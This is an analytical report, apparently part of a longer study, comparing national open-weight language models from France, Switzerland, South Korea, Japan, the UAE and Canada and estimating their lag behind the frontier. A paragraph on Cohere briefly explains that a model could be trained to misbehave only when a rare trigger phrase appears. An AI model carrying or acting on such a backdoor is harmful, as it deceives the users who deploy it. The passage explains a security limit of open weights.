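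An upper limit is harder to find. The best clue comes from *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at a security company tested 26 models on 50 tasks that a detection engineer might do. In each task, a model reads a report about a hacking campaign, searches logs for traces of it, and writes a rule that would raise an alarm the next time. The final rule counts for 65% of the score. The benchmark normally limits a model to 70 messages per task and gives no credit if it runs out, even for steps it has completed. The researchers raised the limit to 300 so that slow models would not fail just because they ran out of messages.

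| Model | Reward | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash (China) | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok 4.6 (closed) | 0.71 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 0.69 | $50 |
| **Mistral Large 4, preview** | 0.68 | $22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 0.68 | $9 |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 0.66 | $13 |
| Inkling (United States) | 0.57 | $9 |

On this job, Large 4 is roughly level with strong closed models from the same year and clearly ahead of every American open model in the test. Garg and colleagues do not rank the leaders, because 50 tasks are too few to separate them. Large 4 understood the reports very well, scoring 0.95, but was weaker at writing the final query, scoring 0.47 against 0.62 for GLM-5.3-flash.

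The GLM-5.2 result helps set an upper limit on Large 4's lag. On the ECI, the frontier passed GLM-5.2 on 18 November 2025. If Large 4 is at least as good as GLM-5.2 in general, as it was by a small margin on this test, it was no more than 11.3 months behind at release. That assumption is less secure than the comparison with Kimi K3, because it extends one narrow test to everything else. The true lag is therefore probably between six and eleven months.

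| Entry | France, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | Mistral Large 4 |
| Release date | 29 October 2026 |
| Licence | Unconfirmed; "Coming soon" during the preview |
| Base | Mistral's own model by its account; unverified |
| Score | 26 on the Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0.2, in place of an ECI score |
| Lag at release | About 6 to 11 months (estimate) |
| Lag now | About 7 to 12 months |
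| Second measure | 0.68 on CTI-REALM for the preview, against 0.69 for Claude Opus 5 |

For comparison, Raschka puts Ergo 175 days (5.7 months) behind the frontier at release, within the range that Amazon's own results allowed. So France trails the United States in open models, but perhaps not by much. The gap looks larger in points. Large 4 is about 14 points below the estimate for Ergo on version 5 of the index, 20 below Kimi K3.1 Pro and 39 below Claude Fable 5.2, though these gaps are approximate because revisions of the index differ slightly.

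Mistral has probably narrowed its gap with the frontier since Large 3. In December 2025, that model scored far below gpt-oss-120b on the Artificial Analysis index, and frontier models had passed gpt-oss-120b on the ECI almost a year earlier. By this comparison, Large 3 was at least 11.5 months behind the frontier at release. However, the comparison puts Large 3 at a disadvantage because it answered without step-by-step reasoning, and the model did much better in Chatbot Arena.

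### Models made for languages, law and research

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German. They also published the training code, intermediate checkpoints and the means to reconstruct the training data. The team removed pages from that data if the website's owner had opted out of AI crawling, even if the pages were copied before the opt-out.

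Liesenfeld argues that Europe should support projects like Apertus instead of Mistral. The European Open Source AI Index, where he made this argument, lists more than 120 models, apparently in order of openness. In the April 2026 version, Apertus is fourth and Mistral Large 3 is in the bottom quarter, well below DeepSeek's R1.

Universities and companies in several countries developed EuroLLM with European Union funding. It covers the Union's 24 official languages and eleven others, and its largest version has 22 billion parameters. OpenEuroLLM, a separate consortium of about 20 organisations, began work in February 2025 on a family of fully open models for European languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, while ASML and other investors put about 45 times that amount into Mistral in a single funding round.

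National projects are usually even smaller. Poland's digital ministry funded PLLuM to give public offices a model that writes good official Polish. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center made Salamandra for Spain's languages, and Sapienza University in Rome made Minerva for Italian.

The frontier lag for these models would be long, but it would mostly measure things their makers did not attempt. Coding makes up a quarter of version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, and science, including research-level physics, makes up another quarter. The index does not test whether a model can explain a Polish tax form, or whether a hospital's lawyers can establish what went into the training data. Researchers who study how a model learns need the data and checkpoints, so a two-year-old model that comes with them is more useful to them than a new one without them.

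The size of the training run doesn't explain the distance either. A standard estimate of the computation used in pretraining is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. This gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, for the larger Apertus, and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for Reflection's Beam, which has 23 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The Swiss universities thus used nearly twice as much computation on pretraining as Reflection, an American startup whose model came out a year later. But Apertus lacks the long reinforcement learning that Reflection did after pretraining, which teaches a model to carry out the coding and office tasks that now count for more in the indexes.

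Progress in general-purpose models may, however, weaken the language argument for the public projects. Maier reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. A ministry that only wants fluent Latvian may soon get it from a much more capable model, if it hasn't already. The language argument then depends on test results in that language, which a project should publish if it wants continued funding. The legal and scientific arguments are more durable, because Mistral shows no sign of publishing its training data, and European rules on general-purpose AI require developers to respect copyright and summarise what they trained on.

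Besides France, Switzerland has the best claim to have trained a large general model from scratch. The larger of its two Apertus models has a fifteenth as many parameters as Mistral's Large 4, but it uses all of them for every token, so it does more arithmetic per token. Its origin is also easier to verify than Large 4's because outsiders can examine its checkpoints and data.

Other countries have trained smaller models of their own. Latvia's Tilde built TildeOpen, with 30 billion parameters, and Salamandra and Minerva each have versions with about seven billion. Germany's best-known developer, Aleph Alpha, got as far as the seven-billion-parameter Pharia before its deal with Canada's Cohere. EuroLLM is also an original model, but its developers are in too many countries to credit it to any one. Poland's PLLuM relies on foreign weights, including those of France's Mistral.

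## South Korea and Japan

South Korea's government decided to compete in model rankings, unlike most of Europe's public projects, which serve a language or a research community with little regard for rankings. It runs a contest in which companies build large models from scratch, and it drops the weaker teams after each round. Japan supports its developers more loosely, and by August 2026 none of its models had scored as high as the best Korean one.

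### How the contest works

The government launched the contest in June 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid confusion over sovereign model* gives the goal as about 95% of the performance of the world's top systems. Segye Ilbo's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다* specifies that the comparison is with the best model released in the previous six months. That target rises whenever a closed lab releases a better model, so a team can improve steadily and still fall further behind.

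South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in 2025, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the internet company Naver, the startup Upstage, and NC AI, which grew out of a games company. It did not choose Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app.

In the first round, the government provided chips to three of the teams, and data and some money to all five. It offered each team 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second half. An official estimated that renting the 1,000 chips for six months would cost 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won (roughly $90 million) for three teams (quoted in 안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). A startup could hardly raise that alone, but Mistral used 3,800 chips of the same generation to train Large 4, nearly four times what each team was promised.

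| Stage | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 2025 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver, Upstage and NC AI enter |
| First evaluation | 15 January 2026 | Naver and NC AI go out |
| Extra selection | Early 2026 | Motif Technologies joins |
| Second evaluation | 18 August 2026 | Motif goes out |
| Third evaluation | Due in mid-February 2027 | Two of the remaining three teams win |

LG came first in every category of the first evaluation. According to ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026), it scored 33.6 out of 40 on benchmarks, 31.6 out of 35 from the expert panel and 25 out of 25 from users. Naver was among the top four on points, but the ministry excluded it because it had borrowed Chinese encoders.

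This left three teams, but the ministry had wanted four, so it reopened one place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined to apply. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms, minus early* (2026), an industry insider said the returns looked small for the risk, and someone at another startup said forming a large consortium was itself a heavy burden. Motif, a startup with a small research staff, took the place.

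### Why the highest-scoring model went out

Motif then built the best Korean model by a wide margin. Lee (2026) reported on 18 August, in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*, that the ministry had eliminated the company despite its strong showing on global benchmarks.

The scoring rules explain most of this. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, a panel of ten experts for 35, and users for 25. The users were 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 15 from a government agency's test of mathematics, Korean, safety and other subjects. 서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, gives the four teams' scores on version 4.1.1 of the index:

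| Model | Developer | Index score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 |

According to a later breakdown, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026), Motif got 11.9 of the 25 contest points for the index, and the four teams averaged 9.48. Each index point was therefore worth about a quarter of a contest point. Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage on the index was worth 2.5 contest points, and its 16-point lead over LG was worth four. The user scores alone differed by five points between the best and worst teams, which could cancel either lead.

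The ministry said only that Motif had rated lower on usability and practical use. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) reports that SK Telecom came first with 70.6 points and Upstage second with 69.9. LG was third. The published averages add up to 68.8, so Motif must have scored between about 65 and 67.5, less than five points behind LG.

A government that wants hospitals and factories to use its models has good reason to ask users about them. But eliminating Motif makes the ministry's account of progress misleading. The ministry said the gap between the best Korean model and the world's best had narrowed from 19 points in January to 16 in August. *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* gives the scores behind this: 51 for GPT-5.2 against 32 for the best Korean model in January, and 63 for Claude Opus 5 against 47 for Motif's model in August. Solar Open 2, the best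 model among the teams that stayed in the contest, trailed Opus 5 by 26 points.

Even the 16-point figure is uncertain, because the index had changed in the meantime. SBS's *독파모 글로벌 평가 '이변'…모티프·업스테이지 1·2위* notes that replacing major benchmarks can move a model's score by 10 to 20 points. If the scores are taken at face value, Motif reached 75% of the leader's score and Upstage 59%, both far below the contest's 95% target.

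### Two programmes instead of one

By October the ministry had conceded that it could not reach its goal with the support it was giving. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said progress had accelerated since Claude Mythos in April and the gap had widened. The ministry kept the contest but gave it the more modest purpose of spreading Korean models through industry and public offices. The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, now wants the models to come closer to the open-weight models people use worldwide.

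The government's draft budget for 2027 would give 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) to a separate programme for frontier AI, about 39 times what the chips for the three teams cost in the second half of 2026. *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* (조, 2026) lists 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, 800 billion won for training data, and 25 billion won to recruit 20 researchers from abroad. The plan still needed parliament's approval, and the ministry expected to start choosing a developer early in 2027.

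This unsettled the companies in the contest. They had joined to win support for a world-class model, but the largest sum is now going to a programme with no chosen developer. Officials first suggested that support for the two winners might change, then said they would keep to the original plan for chips. Ryu pointed out that the application guidelines had always allowed the government to adjust or suspend support. One participating startup told Segye Ilbo that companies bear the whole risk of such policy shifts. The ministry is considering giving the contest's winners an advantage if they apply to the new programme.

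LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are still competing in December 2026. In January the government planned to pick the two winners by the end of the year, but the decision is now due in February 2027. ABC Color's *Corea del Sur anuncia que pondrá en marcha el 15 de diciembre* (2026) reports that SK Telecom, Kakao and the telecoms company KT will launch free AI services based on domestic models on 15 December, as part of a different project. Bae said that project had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services, but nobody outside the government seems to have tested this figure.

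### The Korean models and what their makers claim

Korean developers published two generations of large open models in 2026:

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters (active at a time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | January 2026 | 236 billion (23 billion) |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | January 2026 | 519 billion |
| Solar Open | Upstage | January 2026 | About 100 billion |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | July 2026 | 250 billion (15 billion) |
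| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | July 2026 | 750 billion (37 billion) |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | August 2026 | 688 billion |
| Motif 3 | Motif | August 2026 | 314 billion (13.2 billion) |

Naver's open models are much smaller. Its HyperCLOVA X SEED series runs from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. The largest, from December 2025, contained the vision encoder that led to Naver's elimination from the contest.

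SK Telecom published A.X K1 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Upstage used the same licence for Solar Open but added a condition that products built on the model must credit it. LG and Naver wrote their own licences. A company can change its terms with each generation, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, so the summer models may come with different terms from the January ones.

All the developers describe their models as competitive with strong open-weight ones, despite scores from 31 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. In most cases, the developers measured something else. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) claims that SK Telecom's model matches or beats strong open models in mathematics and Korean, but the index tests neither Korean nor competition mathematics. The government agency's benchmark included both, and A.X K2 came first with 13.4 points out of 15. The average was 13.05, so the test barely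 separated the four models.

Upstage makes a narrower comparison in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which calls Solar Open 2 competitive in English with the strongest open models of similar size, a group that excludes the largest Chinese ones. The company claims that in Korean office work, such as writing reports, the model roughly matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has more than six times as many parameters. On that test, Solar Open 2 scores 86.8 and the first Solar Open 3.4. A jump that large usually means the earlier model could not complete the tasks because it had not learned to work through many steps and produce a finished file.

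LG has the largest gap between reputation and score. K-EXAONE 2.0 has three times as many parameters as the model that won the first evaluation, yet it came last on the index. The same weakness in multi-step work probably explains much of its low ranking. Several of the index's nine tests require a model to use tools or complete office tasks, and LG later disclosed that K-EXAONE 2.0 scored only 16.9 on AutomationBench, one such test. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, described the modest gain as a necessary step in learning to train larger models (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

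In November LG announced K-EXAONE 2.5, which is the same model with more training. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports that it scored 74.6 on AutomationBench, above GLM-5.3 at 71.6 and almost level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a lighter model than DeepSeek's best. LG ran these tests itself, and their scale is hard to compare with the independent one, on which GLM-5.3 scores 62.2. GLM-5.3 beat LG's model on three of the four benchmarks LG published for this kind of work. K-EXAONE 2.5 may well be the strongest Korean model by now, but LG offers it only as a free online service, so it is not open-weight.

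### How Motif caught up

Motif's approach is worth following because the company had few resources. *Motif 3* (2026), its technical report, says the company pretrained the model on 12.5 trillion tokens. The model has 13.2 billion active parameters, so pretraining took about 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what Reflection used to pretrain Beam.

Much of the work came afterwards. Motif made seven specialist models from one general model. It trained six by reinforcement learning, in subjects such as mathematics, office documents and using a computer's command line. The seventh, for software engineering, was trained on examples of successful repairs. Motif then had the general model attempt tasks in each subject, calculated how likely the matching specialist was to write each token, and trained the general model to favour the tokens the specialist was likely to write. The resulting model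 has most of the specialists' skills. Upstage used the same method to combine twelve specialists in Solar Open 2.

The specialists' subjects fairly closely resemble the tests in the Artificial Analysis index. One specialist learned to produce spreadsheets, slides and reports, the kind of work graded in the index's GDPval-AA test. Another earned partial credit for declining to answer questions it couldn't answer correctly, and the index includes a test that penalises confident mistakes. The similarity added to suspicion in South Korea that Motif had trained for the index. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis about this, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting.

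Motif's own results are also mild evidence against the suspicion. Its report compares Motif 3 with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on six benchmarks that the index does not use. Motif 3 scores higher on three, ties on one and scores lower on two, which is slightly better than its record on the index's tests. Training a model on a type of task is legitimate in any case, provided the skill carries over to real work, but the users in the contest seem to have doubted that it did.

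The index also doesn't measure Motif's efficiency with Korean text, which matters to Korean customers. Motif's tokenizer averages 5.31 bytes of Korean text per token, against 3.34 for DeepSeek-V4's. The same Korean document therefore takes 37% fewer tokens, which makes it quicker and cheaper to process.

### How far the best Korean model trails the frontier

Motif 3 is the best Korean open-weight model with an independent score, although its maker is no longer in the contest. It has no ECI score, so estimating its lag behind the frontier requires comparing it with models that have one.

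Motif 3 beats Kimi K2.6 on seven of the 16 results in Motif's report, loses on eight and ties on one. Motif tested its own model and took the rival scores from leaderboards, so small differences mean little, but the two look about equally strong. The frontier passed Kimi K2.6's level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis had scored Motif 3 by 13 August 2026, so the lag is 8.8 months. Gemini 3 Pro raised the frontier by about three points in one day, so the lag would be the same even if Motif 3 were somewhat better than Kimi K2.6.

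If Motif 3 is slightly worse, its lag is longer. It loses ten of the 16 comparisons to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores 149.7 on the ECI, just below GPT-5. A model at that level trails the frontier by 12.2 months, counting from 7 August 2025.

| Entry | South Korea, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | Motif 3 (Motif Technologies) |
| Release date | By 13 August 2026 |
| Licence | Unconfirmed |
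| Base | Motif's own model by its account; the contest's experts also checked the entries' originality |
| Score | 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1.1, in place of an ECI score |
| Lag at release | About 9 to 12 months (estimate) |
| Lag now | About 12 to 16 months |
| Second measure | Level with Kimi K2.6 on 16 results that Motif published |

In August the ministry could say that South Korea ranked third in the world, behind the United States and China. The country lost that place less than two months later, when Mistral opened its preview of Large 4 in October. The third evaluation may change the order again, because LG has promised a model with frontier-level performance by January.

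### Japan

Japan has several capable developers but no open-weight model with an independent score from which to calculate a lag, so its record stays empty. According to the Korean ministry, as reported in OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*, only American, Chinese and Korean models had scored above 40 on the Artificial Analysis index by August 2026. Any Japanese model on the index was therefore at least seven points below Motif 3 and probably lagged further behind the frontier. The ministry added that Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2026 included models from only those three countries, but this is weaker evidence about Japan because the list also omitted France.

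Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, develops the PLaMo models mainly for Japanese. It published the weights of PLaMo-100B in 2024 and, in 2025, those of a 31-billion-parameter PLaMo 3 that it built with a government research institute. Its community licence lets small firms use the models commercially, while larger firms need an agreement. The company sells its main PLaMo models as a service.

LLM-jp, a research consortium led by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, resembles the Swiss Apertus project in publishing data and code as well as weights. In December 2024 it released a model with 172 billion parameters, trained from scratch on about 2.1 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took about twice as much computation as pretraining Motif 3. But the model came out before lengthy reinforcement learning became standard, and researchers value it more for its documentation than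 for the quality of its answers.

Rakuten, an online retailer, has published the largest Japanese model, Rakuten AI 3.0, with about 700 billion parameters. The company built it on China's DeepSeek-V3, so the model's size is weak evidence of what Japan can train by itself.

Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra is a Japanese service that sends parts of a task to other companies' models and combines the results, so it is neither an open-weight model nor a Japanese frontier model. A high score shows that Sakana is good at choosing and coordinating those models, but most of the ability comes from the models themselves, which customers cannot download. Even if Sakana published its coordinating software, users would still need accounts with the American labs, and the system would be much weaker if the labs cut them off. It could switch to open-weight models, but the best of those are Chinese.

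### What the two governments ask in return

South Korea's main condition is that developers train their models from scratch, and its second is that the models be put to use. In the second evaluation, 15 of the experts' 35 points depended on a model's wider impact and the team's plans to contribute to the economy.

Contestants have normally released their models openly, but none of the published scoring categories is specifically for open release. The points for wider impact may reward it indirectly. Hugging Face reportedly praised the project as a good example of government-led open-source policy and proposed joint promotion. Contestants can still withhold the weights of models they develop between rounds, as LG did by offering K-EXAONE 2.5 only as a service.

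Japan is less strict about where a model comes from. Its economy ministry's GENIAC programme pays part of developers' computing costs and encourages them to share what they learn. Rakuten received this support for a model built on DeepSeek's weights, a model that South Korea's rules would have excluded. GENIAC also supports companies that sell access to their models, so it does not appear to require all recipients to publish weights. LLM-jp publishes everything because its members set out to do open research.

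South Korea's frontier programme could make publicly funded models less likely to be released with open weights. The government plans to provide the 4.7 trillion won as an investment, which would give it a stake in the developer. It would then gain when customers pay for access, which is a reason to keep the model closed. The ministry has also justified the programme by the need to defend against cyberattacks, which is another reason not to release the weights.

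## The United Arab Emirates, Canada and other countries

The United Arab Emirates published open-weight models before Mistral released its first. Canada's Cohere followed in 2024, though until May 2026 companies needed a contract to use its best models commercially. India, Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have developed general models too. Few of these models have independent scores, so there is less evidence of how far they trail the frontier than there is for French or South Korean models.

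### Falcon shrinks

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, announced Falcon-40B in March 2023, about three weeks after Meta released the first Llama models. Falcon-40B scores 103.5 on the ECI, below the 106.6 of a Llama version with 33 billion parameters. But any company could build a product on Falcon-40B, whereas Meta allowed only non-commercial use of Llama. Other developers built on the Falcon family. Claire, a French project, used the smaller Falcon-7B as its base, according to Kalra.

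TII then tried to compete on size, and Epoch AI's May 2026 figures suggest that this worked badly:

| Model | Date | ECI | Training computation (operations) | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B (Meta) | February 2023 | 109.3 | 5.5 × 10²³ | No |
| Falcon-40B (TII) | March 2023 | 103.5 | 2.4 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 113.1 | 8.1 × 10²³ | With conditions |
| Falcon-180B (TII) | September 2023 | 111.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | With conditions |
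| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | September 2023 | 111.4 | Not listed | Yes |

Falcon-180B took almost five times as much computation to train as Llama 2 70B, yet it scores two points lower. The margins of error overlap, so the two may have been equal, but even then TII gained little from the extra computation. Three weeks after Falcon-180B's release, Mistral 7B matched it with a twenty-fifth of the parameters. Mistral 7B was also far easier to run, since at the usual 16 bits per parameter it takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Falcon-180B takes up 360 gigabytes, so a user needs at least five 80-gigabyte chips to hold it.

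TII's later models are much smaller. The largest Falcon 3 model, from December 2024, has 10 billion parameters. Falcon-H1, from May 2025, ranges from half a billion to 34 billion parameters, and in January 2026 TII added a seven-billion-parameter version that reasons step by step.

The H in Falcon-H1 stands for hybrid, because each layer runs two methods, attention and a state-space model, side by side and combines the results. Attention, which most language models rely on, compares each new token with all the earlier ones. It can find an exact detail from many pages back, but it has to keep a record of every token, so long documents use a lot of memory. The state-space method keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, which takes far less memory but loses some details. Using both makes long texts practical on modest hardware.

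Axios describes Falcon as built mainly around Arabic, for governments in the region that want an alternative to American and Chinese products. That description fits the recent models better than the first ones, which TII trained mostly on English and other European languages. A small model that handles Arabic well and runs on an office computer is useful to a Gulf ministry, but it is unlikely to be the country's strongest model, a position that another Emirati institution has taken over.

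### K2 gets its own base

The Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI and the technology company G42 released the first K2 Think on 9 September 2025. The model had 32 billion parameters and was built on a Chinese base model. MBZUAI claimed that it performed about as well on mathematical and scientific benchmarks as OpenAI and DeepSeek models with over 200 billion parameters (The National, *UAE's MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system*, 2025). MBZUAI (2025) also said it outperformed models twenty times its size. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon disputed the results, partly because some of the test problems had appeared in the training data.

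On 27 January 2026, MBZUAI released K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model built on the university's own base model, K2-V2. MBZUAI (2026) calls it the first version to be fully open, from the pretraining data to the evaluation. Because outsiders can examine the data, MBZUAI's claim of independence is easier to test than Mistral's or Amazon's. They can also search the data for benchmark questions, which is how the ETH researchers found problems with the first model.

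Some of the benefits claimed for this openness don't depend on it. Hospitals and banks can fine-tune any open-weight model, including the first K2 Think, without sending sensitive data to a cloud provider, though The Week's *Efficiency over scale* (2026) attributes this benefit to the model being fully open. With an independent data pipeline, MBZUAI can now choose and document what goes into its model. The Week says this keeps the model from merely echoing Western or Chinese biases, but most developers draw heavily on the public web, and much of that is in English no matter who filters it.

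Falcon has shrunk while K2 has more than doubled in size. K2 Think V2 still takes little space to store, but like Apertus it uses all its parameters, 70 billion in its case, for every token. Amazon's Ergo is far larger but uses only 55 billion per token. K2 Think V2 therefore suits an organisation with a few chips and modest traffic better than a cloud company with millions of users.

### A state project on American chips

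The Emirati state is involved at every stage. TII is part of Abu Dhabi's government research council, MBZUAI is named after the president, and the president's brother, the national security adviser, chairs G42. The government promoted K2 Think before outsiders could try it. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *In recognition of Sheikh Khalifas contribution to advancing science and technology* (2025) announced the coming release to mark the late president's birthday and called the model the most advanced open-source reasoning model in the world.

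This government support funds Emirati developers and lets them continue after an expensive disappointment, as TII did after Falcon-180B. But a government that wants prestige may be satisfied with a bold announcement. South Korea's contest at least required its teams to submit to outside tests.

The UAE's hardware comes from the United States. AI CERTs, citing the Financial Times, reports that K2 Think V2 required fewer than 2,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, compared with the 3,000 that Mistral used for Large 3. Cerebras, a Californian company that makes unusually large chips, provides some of the computing power that runs the finished model, and joined MBZUAI in announcing it as "fully sovereign".

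Companies need American approval to export advanced chips to the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same allowance. G42's allowance is more than three times the number of chips Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning, so a lack of chips need not hold the country back while the approval lasts. If the United States withdrew it, MBZUAI would keep K2 Think V2 but would struggle to train a much larger successor.

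### How far K2 Think V2 trails the frontier

K2 Think V2 has no ECI score from which to estimate the UAE's lag. Falcon-180B has one, but using it would give an absurd result. GPT-4 passed Falcon-180B's level in March 2023, so the UAE would appear to be almost 45 months behind on 1 December 2026.

The Financial Times' *UAE launches 'sovereign' open AI model to counter Chinese rivals* is a better clue. It reports that K2 Think V2 performed at a similar level to equivalent open models from Nvidia, OpenAI and Alibaba. OpenAI's comparable open models at the time were the two gpt-oss models. The frontier passed the level of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, with o1 on 17 December 2024. If K2 Think V2 was about as good as gpt-oss-120b, it was 13.3 months behind the frontier when it came out. The lag would be the same if it was slightly better or somewhat worse, but could be longer if it was only as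 good as the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

This is a rough estimate from one sentence in a newspaper. The release date is also uncertain. Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* gives an earlier date, 15 December 2025, possibly because the base model came out that month.

| Entry | United Arab Emirates, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | K2 Think V2 (MBZUAI), as far as independent tests show |
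| Release date | 27 January 2026 |
| Licence | Unconfirmed; MBZUAI describes the model as fully open |
| Base | K2-V2, MBZUAI's own |
| Score | No ECI score |
| Lag at release | About 13 months or more (rough estimate) |
| Lag now | About 23 months or more |
| Second measure | Tied for first on Artificial Analysis' Openness Index, which does not measure capability |

The UAE's models do better on openness than on capability. Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told the Financial Times that K2 Think V2 was the most intelligent model at its level of openness. It was also good at avoiding false statements. These strengths matter more to researchers and cautious institutions than to people who want the best coding assistant.

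### Cohere changes its licence

Cohere, in Toronto, sells language models to businesses. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, helped introduce the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised the company up to C$240 million towards computing power, so its models count as sovereign even though they are commercial products.

In April 2024, Cohere's Command R+ was briefly the highest-ranked open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, in sixth place overall and ahead of one version of GPT-4 (Willison, *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena*). But Cohere released it for non-commercial use only, and did the same with Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model, in March 2025.

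Cohere's non-commercial licence lets a university study a model and a company try it out, but the company must sign a contract with Cohere before using it to serve customers, much as it would for a closed model. Cloud companies cannot compete on price to host it. In Kalra's model list, apparently ordered by openness, Command A is third from the bottom.

On 20 May 2026, Cohere released Command A+ under Apache 2.0. According to VentureBeat, this was the first time it had used that licence for a language model. Commercial use no longer requires a contract. Three weeks later, the company released a small coding model, North Mini Code, on the same terms. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 33.4 on coding, close to the 35.2 of a slightly larger Qwen model, but found it weak at other kinds of work. The second Apache release makes it more likely that Cohere has changed its policy permanently.

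### The business of private deployment

Cohere (2026) aims Command A+ at governments, banks and operators of critical infrastructure that want to keep their data on their own machines, in some cases on networks with no outside connection. These customers often own a fixed number of chips, so a model that can run on them is more useful than a slightly better one that needs more chips.

Command A+ has 218 billion parameters, of which about 25 billion are active at a time. At four bits each, the parameters take up 109 gigabytes, which leaves some working memory on two Nvidia H100 chips. Kimi K3 takes up fourteen times as much space. Compressing a model this much usually makes it worse. To limit the loss of quality, Cohere trained the compressed version to match the full model's token probabilities, much as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, according to LabIndex.

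Cohere can give the weights away and still have something to sell because its customers also need someone to install the model, connect it to their files and fix it when it breaks. According to Cohere's technical documentation, people can download the model under Apache 2.0 or buy a deployment from the company under a commercial agreement. The free version also reassures buyers that they could keep using the model if Cohere failed or raised its prices.

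Cohere also promises "zero hidden backdoors" because customers can see the whole model. This selling point is weaker. Holding the weights helps, but a developer could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a certain rare phrase, and no customer can test every phrase. There is no sign that Cohere has done this, but open weights alone cannot rule out such a backdoor in a Canadian or Chinese model.

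There is independent evidence that Command A+ usually declines questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) reports that it answered only 9% of difficult factual questions correctly. On the rest, it avoided a false answer 86% of the time, the best rate of any model tested. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got 9 right and about 13 wrong, and declined the other 78 or so. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives its overall score of −4. This is tolerable in a bank where the model can look up the answer in the bank's own documents, but without documents it will decline most questions this difficult.

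### How far Command A+ trails the frontier

Command A+ scored 37 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch, about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small closed models. Haiku scores 143.1 on the ECI, slightly above o1. If Command A+ would also score 143.1, the first model to surpass it was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, which puts Command A+ 13.8 months behind the frontier at release. If it would score even half a point lower, o1 had already surpassed it, and the lag grows to 17.1 months.

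A comparison with the Chinese model GLM-4.7 supports the lower figure as a minimum. GLM-4.7 scored 42 on version 4.0 of the index, and Command A+ scored 37 on what LabIndex says is the same version. Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed GLM-4.7's level on the ECI by March 2025, so it had presumably passed Command A+'s level too.

| Entry | Canada, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
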